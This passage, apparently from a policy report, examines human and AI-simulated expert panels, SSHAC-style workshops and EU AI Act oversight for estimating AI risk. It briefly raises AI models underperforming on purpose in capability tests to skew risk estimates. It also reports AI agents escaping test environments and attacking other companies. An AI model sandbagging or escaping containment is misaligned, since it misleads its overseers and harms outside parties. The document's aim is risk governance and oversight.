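The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human panel's on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, so in some cases the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's, even though their probabilities were close.

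The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and Murray and colleagues suggest that the five personas may have been too alike. The simulated panel sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, although its instructions made clear that this model could also solve all the easier ones. The human estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, but the humans had seen all the tasks side by side, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates with difficulty.

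The human experts' estimates also had problems. An expert who knows that colleagues disagree with them has a reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how consistently each expert gave wider ranges where they disagreed more with the group, using a correlation that would be 1 for a perfect match. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were far from the group without being any less certain. One expert's estimate of a value with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same estimate of one quantity for every task. A facilitator should ask experts about answers like these before combining them.

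Several disagreements were about how criminals work. Some experts doubted that AI would create many new ransomware attackers, because newcomers need a reputation and money to join an established gang (one gang had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin). Others thought newcomers could reuse old ransomware code and work alone. Investigators could partly settle this by studying how gangs recruit. It is harder to settle whether skill at hacking tasks is evidence of skill at negotiating a ransom, and many experts doubted that they could draw any conclusion from the benchmark.

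Another dispute may have arisen because the question was ambiguous. Some experts argued that AI would raise the average success rate by helping weaker gangs, and others replied that weaker gangs carry out fewer attacks. Both can be right, because the average can be taken across gangs or across attacks. In a hypothetical case, 10 strong gangs carry out 80 per cent of all attacks and succeed in 60 per cent of theirs, while 90 weak gangs carry out the rest and succeed in 20 per cent of theirs. If AI doubles the weak gangs' success rate, the average across gangs rises by 18 percentage points, but the average across attacks rises by only 4. The organiser has to specify which average to estimate, and for total damage it is the average across attacks.

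The comparison also casts doubt on some results for the other eight scenarios. In two of them, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the best AI of the time appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts explained that AI tools would get in the attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

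### Testing language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. In their full procedure, five personas give estimates and reasons, another AI model summarises them without attributing them, and the personas revise their answers. Rerunning the ransomware study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

Since nobody knows the true probability of a ransomware attack succeeding, Lorenz and Fritz first used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores and descriptions, and asked for the missing number. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and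 benchmarks, the panels lost most of their accuracy, which suggests that they had been using the names.

The panels could have remembered published scores instead of estimating them. To check this, Lorenz and Fritz asked for scores on the oldest benchmark, Cybench, without giving any other information. The errors were about three to four times as large, so simple recall is unlikely to explain the panels' accuracy. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The tests also used a single round of answers, so they don't show whether later rounds make estimates more accurate.

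Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with AI panels. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the same panel's by 12.8 points. On a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both AI panels' median estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

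In the ransomware study, the human and simulated panels differed most on how many criminal groups would attack if AI could solve the hardest tasks. The baseline was 10 groups. The human panel's median estimate was 30, compared with 27 for the panel simulated by GPT-5.1 and 175 for the one simulated by Opus 4.1. Murray and colleagues had found that their simulated panel gave lower quantities than humans did. Simulated panels therefore have no consistent bias that an organiser could correct for, and their estimates depend on which AI model simulates the experts.

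A misunderstanding about ransom payments shows how discussion can make a panel's estimates worse. The worksheet stated that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. The risk model needed only the second figure, because it included the chance of payment elsewhere. Four of the five personas in each AI panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, which would have counted the chance of payment twice. One Opus persona read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After seeing the panel's average of $254,000, it cut its answer to $275,000, and the reason it gave was that it had been an outlier. This change brought the panel closer to agreement on the wrong reading. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first answer for the easiest task was within 6 per cent of $550,000.

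### Whether AI should estimate the risk from AI

Using an AI model to estimate the danger of AI looks circular. If a model has learned something false about AI capabilities in training, its risk estimates will contain the same error. A model that underperforms on purpose in dangerous-capability tests could also give misleadingly low risk estimates. A developer could also try several AI models as panellists and publish the result it likes best.

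Lorenz and Fritz reply that an estimator, human or AI, can earn trust by passing tests with known answers. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI estimates are worthless in principle. Human experts can't prove their estimates of ransomware risk either, and few panels test their members.

But the tests are easier than the real task, because most of the hidden scores lay within the range of scores that the panel could see. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent shown, as a new frontier model would. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 also did about equally well on the known answers, yet their estimates of the number of attackers differed by a factor of more than six, so passing the tests was not enough to show which model to believe. Mario Fritz is also a co-author of the cyber study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

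For now, a simulated panel is better for preparing a human panel than for replacing one. It can find ambiguous questions with little effort, as it did with the ransom payments, and show which quantities are worth the experts' time. A developer that uses simulated estimates in a risk assessment should use at least two AI models, including one from another company, and disclose every run. It should also count each AI model as one expert, however many personas the model plays, because in the ransomware study, personas on the same AI model ended up 0.5 percentage points apart after discussion, while the same persona on different AI models remained 4.4 points apart.

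### A forecast that failed within months

Experts can also be wrong together, as a study of biological risk shows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how 13 possible advances in AI would change that probability.

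The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 per cent. This estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if, in early 2026, AI were to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it. The institute thinks AI has probably also passed a second threshold, on long written questions about creating biological threats.

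The experts might not put the risk at 1.5 per cent now. They gave that figure for a world they considered unlikely, and some may have reasoned that such a world would also have faster AI progress in general. An expert who learns that o3 passed the test might instead conclude that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought. The institute would have to ask the same experts again to learn their current estimate. A conditional estimate is most useful when experts also explain which part of causing the harm the condition would make easier.

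The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept model weights private and protected the models against misuse, and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This lower estimate is as hard to check as the others.

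### What moved the experts closer together

In the institute's later survey, by Parry and colleagues, forecasters made the opposite error and overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 16 per cent, and the actual result was 5.2 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but knowledge of viruses didn't guarantee a good forecast. Because forecasters have erred in both directions, a regulator can't correct experts' estimates by always raising them or always lowering them.

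The median risk estimate in the later survey was again 0.3 per cent, though for a slightly broader range of outbreaks. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. Quoting the 0.3 per cent without this range would be misleading, because the matching medians alone suggest stable agreement.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. Their estimates for hypothetical future trials also converged considerably. This convergence would be encouraging if the trial's results had caused it, but respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and Parry and colleagues can't separate the two effects. A future organiser could separate them by splitting the panel, as in a Delphi process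 that tests for pressure to conform.

Respondents also predicted the results if researchers repeated the trial. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Every panel that estimates a catastrophic risk should also answer a few questions like these that a trial or benchmark can settle within a year or two. The organiser can then use the results to reweight the experts or to ask them again, long before anyone could check their estimate of the catastrophic risk.

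## Running workshops that settle or map disagreement

Two panels that each quantify a risk may still use different models and get different numbers. This happened in US nuclear safety in the 1980s, when two large studies estimated how strongly earthquakes might shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Data were limited, so both studies relied heavily on expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) reports that experts differed significantly within each study, as did the two studies' average results. The estimated danger to a plant could therefore depend on which study an engineer used.

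In the mid-1990s, the NRC, the US Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how later studies should use experts. The committee deliberated for four years, and the NRC published its recommendations in 1997. In 2012, NRC staff added practical guidance based on 15 years of studies, and the 2018 guidelines updated that guidance.

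### What counts as a defensible range

The committee accepted that experts can legitimately interpret the same scarce data in different ways, so a SSHAC study aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits.

Analysts set out rival views in a logic tree, a diagram with a branch for each view. Each branch has a weight, such as 60 per cent for one account of how earthquake shaking fades with distance and 40 per cent for another. Each path through the tree gives a result with its own weight.

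The word "defensible" also means that the experts who build the tree must drop a model they consider indefensible, rather than give it a small weight just to seem open-minded. Even a small weight can distort the average. Suppose the credible risk models put yearly damage from an AI-enabled attack near $100 million, and the team gives a weight of 2 per cent to an indefensible model that predicts $10 billion. That branch alone adds $200 million to the average. The team can also make the opposite error and consider too narrow a range of outcomes. NRC guidance warns that experts tend to underestimate their own uncertainty and that the published models may not cover every plausible outcome, so the team may have to build new ones.

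The NRC acknowledges that no calculation can prove that a study has captured the range. Confidence has to come from how the team worked and from reviewers who watched it work. This is the procedure's weakest point, and it is why so many of the rules concern who does what.

### Separate roles for advocates and judges

Proponent experts argue for a particular model. They must disclose its assumptions and defend it against challenge, but they have no say in how much weight it gets. Resource experts present data, including the gaps and uncertainties, without arguing for a conclusion about the hazard. A technical integration team evaluates the models and data and builds the logic tree. Its members must judge impartially, even when they developed one of the models.

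People can change roles if they announce it. A member of the integration team might argue for her own model for an hour and then go back to judging. According to the NRC, some people who did this revealed weaknesses in their own models, and a few proposed dropping those models.

The sponsor pays for the study and specifies what it must deliver. Once work begins, the sponsor may answer questions and announce changes to the schedule or deliverables, but must not otherwise intervene.

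A peer review panel follows the study from the project plan to the final report, because a flaw found only at the end could mean repeating almost all of the work. The panel checks whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical choices, not whether the reviewers would have chosen the same weights. At the end, it writes a closure letter with its verdict on both points.

Larger SSHAC studies hold three workshops. At the first, participants identify the most important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents of rival models debate them in front of the integration team. At the third, the team presents a preliminary model and the reviewers challenge it. The experts are expected to learn from each other and revise their views, whereas conventional expert elicitation, as the NRC describes it, assumes that they arrive ready to answer.

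The guidelines also include precautions against anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have already seen. Analysts show early results relative to a base case, so that nobody can steer towards a familiar figure. The NRC advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people become reluctant to abandon work they have documented.

### Four levels of effort

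Studies come in four levels. All have the same aim, and all need a review panel and an integration team of at least two people.

| Level | People making and reviewing the assessment | Contact with other experts | Who builds the logic tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two assessors and two reviewers | Little or none | One small team |
| 2 | A small team and at least two reviewers | Individual calls, meetings or emails | One or more small teams, which revise the model after trial calculations |
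| 3 | At least five assessors per team and about four to seven reviewers | Three workshops | Each team builds one shared tree |
| 4 | Five to ten experts, or four to six small teams, per subject, and about four to seven reviewers | Three workshops | Each expert or team builds a tree, and a facilitator combines them |

A full seismic study usually has one team for the sources of earthquakes and another for the shaking they cause, so a Level 3 study needs at least ten assessors and four reviewers, plus managers, analysts and invited experts. The project manager works on it at least half-time.

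The NRC describes costs only in relative terms. Cost, time and complexity increase most between Levels 2 and 3. Level 4 costs somewhat more than Level 3 because the facilitator has to meet each expert or team separately, but the NRC considers the two levels equally reassuring to a regulator. Sponsors have mostly preferred Level 3. They can also add a single workshop to a Level 2 study, which gives part of the benefit of Level 3 for less money.

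In March 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked every US nuclear plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard using current methods (NRC, *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*). Every plant can now draw on a Level 3 study. Teams have also used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

This is good evidence that experts can follow the procedure and that regulators find it useful, but much weaker evidence that the estimates are more accurate, because strong earthquakes at any one plant are too rare to check them against. The NRC expects SSHAC studies to remain usable for longer and to shorten its reviews, but it is not a neutral judge, since it co-sponsored the committee and wrote the guidance. It also warns that following every rule does not guarantee that a regulator will accept a study.

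### A procedure for rival AI risk models

Suppose a regulator wants to know why a scenario-based simulation and a Bayesian network give different results for ransomware risk. The organiser first recruits a small integration team with no stake in either method, and a separate review panel. Some weeks before the workshop, everyone receives the same evidence, including incident data, benchmark results, uplift studies and a list of each risk model's assumptions. Participants write down their initial views before they hear anyone else's.

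At the workshop, the people who collected the data explain its limits. An advocate for each method then presents it, names its weakest assumption and answers questions from the other advocate and the integration team. The team should ask for technical reasons whenever someone prefers a model, because experts often favour models that are familiar or written by people they know.

Both advocates then run their models on one common scenario, with the same attackers, targets, AI model, time period and unit of harm. In an invented example, the simulation puts yearly damage at $120 million and the network puts it at $20 million. Both assume that each successful attack costs $2 million. The team can trace the gap by changing the simulation one step at a time until it matches the network:

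| Change to the simulation | Yearly damage | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No change: 1,000 attempts, of which 6 per cent succeed | $120 million | |
| Use the network's figure of 500 attempts | $60 million | Data |
| Also use its success rate of 4 per cent | $40 million | Judgement |
| Also let improved defences stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded | $20 million | Structure |

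The sixfold gap comes from three factors multiplied together: 2 from the data, 1.5 from judgement and 2 from structure. Better incident records could settle the number of attempts, and a trial or a new round of elicitation could narrow the difference over the success rate. The structural difference may disappear once the simulation's advocate agrees to include defences, though someone still has to estimate how much those defences stop.

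In this example, each step changes the estimate by the same factor whatever the order. In more complicated risk models, the order can affect how much each difference seems to matter, so the team should try several orders. A difference's average effect over all possible orders is called its Shapley value. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested a related check on a single risk model: whether the ranking of its variables by importance stays the same when the experts' inputs change.

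During the workshop, the team should show results as multiples of a base case rather than in dollars. Otherwise, if participants know that the regulator's limit is $100 million, those with an interest in the result will know how far they need to move it.

If the team decides that both sides' positions are defensible on all three points, the logic tree has eight paths, with damage ranging from $20 million to $120 million. The report should list all eight results, which are more useful than their equally weighted average of about $56 million. Only the $120 million path exceeds the regulator's limit, and it combines the high number of attempts, the high success rate and no improvement in defences. If the regulator can establish that the network is right on any one of these points, it knows that damage stays below the limit, so it can start with the point that is cheapest to investigate.

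The report should give the reasons for accepting or rejecting each position and describe what evidence would settle the remaining disputes. Participants should confirm in writing that it represents their views correctly. SSHAC Level 2 studies require this of the outside experts they consult, and the NRC finds that paying these experts helps ensure they complete the process. Finally, the review panel publishes its own letter, including any objections the team didn't resolve.

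Developers can share some of this cost. Seismologists often do one regional study and then adapt it to individual sites. NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* describes a large shared study, a Level 3 project that produced a model of ground shaking for central and eastern North America, which NRC staff then evaluated. The NRC also sponsored a Level 2 study of how site conditions affect shaking. Similarly, one large workshop could produce a shared ransomware model, and each developer could add its own test results and safeguards in a smaller study. Sharing a model would also make results easier to compare, but a mistake in it would affect every developer.

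### What 22 experts agreed on

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 had the more modest aim of identifying open questions, which the report expressly leaves unanswered. The workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. The report covers misuse in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and some forms of loss of control. The questions concern the structure of risk models, their scope and level of detail, the use of evidence, validation and updating, and the institutions needed to oversee them.

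The experts increasingly agreed that the field needs several risk models. One reason is that a model for deciding whether risk has crossed a threshold has to be clear near that threshold, while one for choosing safeguards has to represent the causes of harm accurately. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the results of several models, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can check their models' performance every day and weight them accordingly. AI risk models have no such record, so their weights would be a matter of opinion.

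The experts wanted benchmarks that fit particular scenarios, and they thought better standards for reporting evaluations would be a useful early step. They generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates to a risk model, and that updating on a fixed schedule is not enough on its own. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, a new test result, or the failure of an important assumption. The assumption trigger works only if somebody keeps a list of the assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the modellers are in it. The experts didn't agree on how often to update the model.

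They also left larger questions open, such as which type of diagram suits which risk and how many scenarios are enough. If a risk model covers only some of the ways harm could occur, its total is probably a lower bound, which may be good enough for comparing safeguards but not for declaring a system safe. They disagreed about how much detail the data can support, and whether skilled general forecasters or AI-simulated experts can replace specialists.

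Validation may be the hardest open question. Since nobody can check a whole risk model against past catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of it. Modellers could predict the result of an uplift trial, compare the prediction with the actual result, and only then put that result into the risk model. This would test one step in the model, but not its estimate of total harm.

Most of the points of agreement are so general that Team A and Team B could accept them and keep their own methods, and the AI Office couldn't use them to decide whether a particular risk model is good enough. The triggers for updating are the most practical result, because a regulator could write them into a requirement once someone defines terms such as "much more capable".

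### How the workshop compares with SSHAC

| Safeguard | SSHAC Level 3 study | Workshop of 22 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | Proponents defend them under questioning | The report compares the assumptions and strengths of two proposals |
| Neutral judges | An integration team has to evaluate impartially | People who developed the two proposals drafted the report |
| Common case | The team calculates results for the same site or region | The report doesn't run the two methods on one scenario |
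| Record of positions | The team gives reasons for including or excluding each model | The report uses phrases such as "broad agreement", without vote counts |
| Outside review | A panel follows the study from the start | Five named people reviewed the manuscript |

Two of the report's four drafters, Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, had worked on the Bayesian network proposal, and the other two, Malcolm Murray and Jakub Kryś, had worked on scenario-based simulation. This was a safeguard, because each pair could object if the other described its method unfairly. But everyone who wrote the first draft had a stake in one of the methods, and both pairs share an interest in concluding that quantitative risk models are necessary and that the field needs more than one of them.

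Seven of the report's 11 authors had helped develop one of these two methods or the banded method by Wisakanto and colleagues. One of the five reviewers, Richard Mallah, is a co-author of the banded method, which the report praises. The conclusions may well be right, but they would be more convincing if people from another field, such as nuclear safety, had acted as judges.

A Level 3 study would have cost far more than an exploratory workshop, so it would be unfair to judge the workshop by that standard. The workshop is closest to the first of the three SSHAC workshops, which identifies the main issues before anyone defends a model. A regulator can likewise use its results as a list of questions for a more formal process.

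### Workshops for the European rules

Participants in the workshop on the state of the art, held on 22 October 2025, discussed an early version of the memo by Eder, Oueslati and colleagues. According to The Future Society, the participants included experts in AI and other high-risk fields, and some became co-authors.

Inviting people from other high-risk fields was a good choice, because they may notice when AI specialists are reinventing an old method or repeating an old mistake. But participants who became co-authors can't also count as independent supporters of the memo. The Future Society's summary sets out the final proposal without describing the objections to the draft, so it isn't clear whether the three criteria held up under serious criticism. Publishing the draft, the comments and the replies would have shown this with little extra work.

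The AI Office is also paying for workshops on risk modelling, under contracts from a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Their advantages over the earlier workshops are a dedicated budget and a regulator that needs the results.

The AI Office could draw on the NRC's rules to use those advantages without dictating the conclusions. It should decide what the contractors must deliver, attend the workshops as an observer and leave the technical judgements to the experts. The NRC recommends that regulators attend and that organisers set aside time for observers' questions at the end of each day. For each risk, the AI Office could ask for a common scenario, the results of every run, the reasons for each disputed choice and a letter from independent reviewers.

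Contractors need rules as well. Participants in research by Jackson and colleagues warned that an organisation should not audit an AI developer it has previously provided services to. A contractor with its own risk model has a similar conflict of interest. It could take part as the model's proponent, but someone else should chair the session and write up the verdict.

### Rank, money and outside pressure

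Senior people have more influence in a face-to-face workshop than in an anonymous Delphi process. SSHAC studies may add to this problem, because the NRC wants reviewers and team leaders whom their colleagues regard highly. A junior analyst who has found an error in a famous researcher's model may keep quiet.

The guidelines contain several partial remedies. Reviewers serve as individuals and may not represent their employers. No single organisation should dominate the integration team, and its leader must arrange to remove any member who persistently takes sides. For AI workshops, an organiser could also collect written objections beforehand and read them out without names, and a chair could ask the least senior people to speak first.

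The NRC doesn't automatically exclude people with conflicts of interest, but recommends documenting the conflicts. A stricter rule would suit AI, at least for the integration team, because a few companies have a lot at stake and fund or employ many of the specialists. Company staff could still take part as resource experts or proponents.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

A SSHAC report has to be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the analysis, but a workshop on biological weapons can't publish that much detail. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study supported a tiered system in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers.

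Some participants thought that the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because public catalogues already list the steps. In biology, the structure itself may be the dangerous part, because a diagram of every step needed to make a pathogen, with the likely points of failure marked, could help an attacker even without probabilities. Organisers should therefore decide separately for each risk what to withhold.

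The review panel has to see all the material, or it can vouch in its letter only for the part that is safe to publish. This limits who can serve on the panel. For the most sensitive scenarios, the organiser may need a few reviewers with security clearance to read the withheld material and tell the rest of the panel whether it supports the conclusions.

Companies may keep risks secret because revealing a way to misuse an AI model before they have a fix could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose such risks in good faith. They also wanted an independent body to collect sensitive information, such as NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which came about because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Legal protection would have to be narrow enough that a company couldn't escape responsibility for a danger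 just by mentioning it at a workshop.

### A small group or broad participation

Jackson and colleagues' participants thought that opening a process to more people can make it more legitimate, but also makes consensus harder and creates more opportunities for strategic pressure. A small specialist group can work faster, they thought, but others may not trust it or give it the information it needs.

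SSHAC studies avoid part of this trade-off by letting dozens of people supply data, argue for models or observe, while a small team decides on the result and takes responsibility for it. An AI regulator could extend this approach by first running a Delphi process to find out which questions divide the wider field, then giving the most important ones to a workshop. After the workshop, it could publish a draft for comment.

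The right mix of participants also depends on the question. A few malware specialists can judge how often a piece of code would get past a security filter, and adding 100 members of the public would not improve their answer. But specialists have no special authority on how much risk a society should accept, so they should not settle that question by choosing a threshold in a technical workshop.

### Standing international assessments

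Experts at a workshop answer a few questions once, but a standing body can return to the same questions every few years. Jackson and colleagues' participants saw the appeal of an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The IPCC brings together published research, including results from climate models built by separate teams. It can also assess how good the models are, because researchers can compare them with the measured climate. Governments influence the IPCC directly by approving its summary for policymakers line by line. Jackson and colleagues report concerns that the need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They add that its findings have historically understated the pace of climate change, compared with the upper range of model projections. AI companies and the governments that want them to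 succeed would have similar reasons to press for low estimates.

The *International AI Safety Report* synthesises research on what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and ways of managing those risks. Governments nominate members of its advisory panel, but the chair and writers control the text, so no government can veto a sentence. The report reviews the evidence for risk management methods in general, but doesn't assess whether a particular method is good enough for a regulator.

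The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and governments influence the panel mainly by appointing them. The panel is meant to produce policy-relevant summaries of research without telling governments what to do, so it is unlikely to tell the AI Office which risk model to accept.

These two AI assessments can supply evidence for a workshop and highlight disagreements that deserve one. Neither is likely to involve running two risk models on the same scenario to find out why their results differ. A new standing body could do this if it had technical staff, access to confidential data and funding that didn't depend on AI developers. It would also need permission to publish conclusions its members disagree on, because a rule requiring unanimity would let any member who preferred a low estimate block a higher one.

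## How regulators can adopt, apply and revise the consensus

Companies don't have to use a method that an expert group endorses until a regulator or legislature gives that endorsement legal force. How much force it has determines who must prove what when someone disputes a company's method.

### Five degrees of legal force

Suppose experts conclude that developers should test an AI model's hacking skills on simulated networks with active defences, but one company uses only a public benchmark. The table lists ways regulators could use the experts' conclusion, from weakest to strongest.

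| Legal use | A company that follows the experts | A company that does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Can cite the experts in its defence | Is in breach only if the regulator shows that its method is inadequate, with the experts' view as one piece of evidence |
| Published guidance | Can expect no objection, but has no guarantee | Has broken no rule, but should expect questions |
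| Standard to follow or depart from with reasons | Needs no further reasons for its choice | Must give reasons, which the regulator then judges |
| Presumption of compliance | Complies unless the regulator can show otherwise | Must prove that it meets the law in another way |
| Binding rule | Must prove only that it carried out the method properly | Is in breach, even if its own method was better |

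Guidance also constrains the regulator, because EU courts expect the Commission to give reasons when it departs from guidelines it has published.

Lawyers place the Code itself at different points on this scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that compliance with the Code gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but the Act's wording is weaker. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, companies can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until standards exist, but the Act reserves the presumption for European standards. In practice the difference may be small for risk modelling and evaluations. The Code requires methods that are "at least" state of the art, so a company has to defend its method to show that it followed the Code.

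A future European standard could weaken the test. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the definition of state of the art that the Commission gave to the standards bodies, which covers consolidated findings and accepted good practice but not necessarily experimental research. If a standard for general-purpose models used that definition, a company could earn a presumption of conformity with a method that falls short of the Code's "forefront". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) notes that nobody has settled whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. If they determine it, an expert who thinks a standard is out of date has no independent benchmark to appeal to.

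Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, must show another adequate way of complying with the Act. The Act itself still requires them to do state-of-the-art model evaluations, but only the Code requires state-of-the-art risk modelling. A non-signatory can therefore more easily dispute Team A's and Team B's risk modelling methods than their tests.

The Commission may also set binding common rules by implementing act if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Binding rules would be premature for most of the methods in this field. A presumption would be premature too, because it would protect a company that used a weak method from the regulator best placed to object. Asking companies to follow a method or explain why they didn't fits the evidence better. It puts some pressure on them to use the method but leaves them room to show that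 it is wrong.

### A process for deciding what is accepted

The memo by Eder, Oueslati and colleagues also proposes a process for applying its three criteria. First, somebody monitors existing risk management for gaps, for example when a new kind of risk appears. Anyone may then develop a method to fill the gap and send the evidence to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to other experts. Finally, the AI Office assesses the method, with help from the Scientific Panel if needed, and announces any change in the state of the art.

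The Future Society lists five recommendations for making this work:

- The AI Office should publish guidance on the assessment, including how to measure a method's effectiveness.
- It should create secure channels for submitting and sharing evidence.
- The Scientific Panel should have a formal role, with the power to give opinions on disputed or important claims.
- The AI Office should regularly collect views from existing networks, such as leading researchers, AI security institutes and its own Network of Evaluators.
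- It should keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

The register matters most to people outside the companies. The AI Office can now tell companies what it considers state of the art through the Signatory Taskforce, where it meets the Code's signatories. An academic with a better test has no comparable way to learn what the test must improve on. If the Taskforce became the main place for settling what counts as state of the art, accepted provider practice could also become the standard again by default.

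The process is less clear about who does the monitoring. A company that finds a gap in its own method has little reason to report it, and outsiders may not know which method it used. The AI Office could reduce this problem by reading the reasons companies must record under Measure 10.1 and publishing a yearly list of gaps without naming the companies.

### What the Scientific Panel can and can't do

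*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. The European Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms, and at least four-fifths must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission usually assigns a task to a rapporteur and two contributors. The panel publishes its opinions, except for confidential material.

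The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a systemic risk. A simple majority of all members must support it, which means 31 votes on a 60-member panel. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it. The panel can also request information from a company if a third of its members agree (20 of 60) and the AI Office considers the request necessary and proportionate.

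Only the rapporteur and contributors may see the information that a company hands over. If an alert depended on that information, at least 28 of the 31 members voting in favour would have to trust the three colleagues who had seen it. The restriction protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but a method's critics on the panel may be unable to check the evidence for it. The Commission could appoint at least one known critic as a contributor when a method is in dispute.

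During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests, including relevant interests of close family, and the AI Office can dismiss those who break the rules. These rules are good safeguards against company influence, but they don't impose a waiting period on someone who has just left a company.

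The Regulation's conflict-of-interest rules are weaker against an expert's attachment to a method. An expert who invented a method would have to declare that interest, and the Commission takes conflicts into account when it assigns tasks. But the Regulation doesn't expressly stop the inventor from voting when the whole panel considers that method. The panel could ban this in its own rules of procedure.

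Pay may also affect what the panel works on. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so members who raise an unwelcome question on their own initiative are not paid for it. Their one inexpensive tool is a public hearing, which the Chair may ask the Secretariat to organise if three members want it. A hearing would suit a dispute between advocates of two risk models, because the panel must publish who took part and what it concluded.

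### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model.

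The European Commission has begun enforcing the EU AI Act by requesting information from companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from late August. One covered safety and security, including outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments, which would let it check a company's result directly.

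On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* adds that the Scientific Panel contributed questions, including about what the companies had changed in their risk assessments.

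That uses expert judgement as background knowledge. The Commission appointed the panel in June. When the panel met on 23 November, it was still working out the scope of its first projects, and the Commission's account of the meeting mentions no opinion on any method. The first real decision about the state of the art may therefore come from a dispute over a company's answers, before any register exists.

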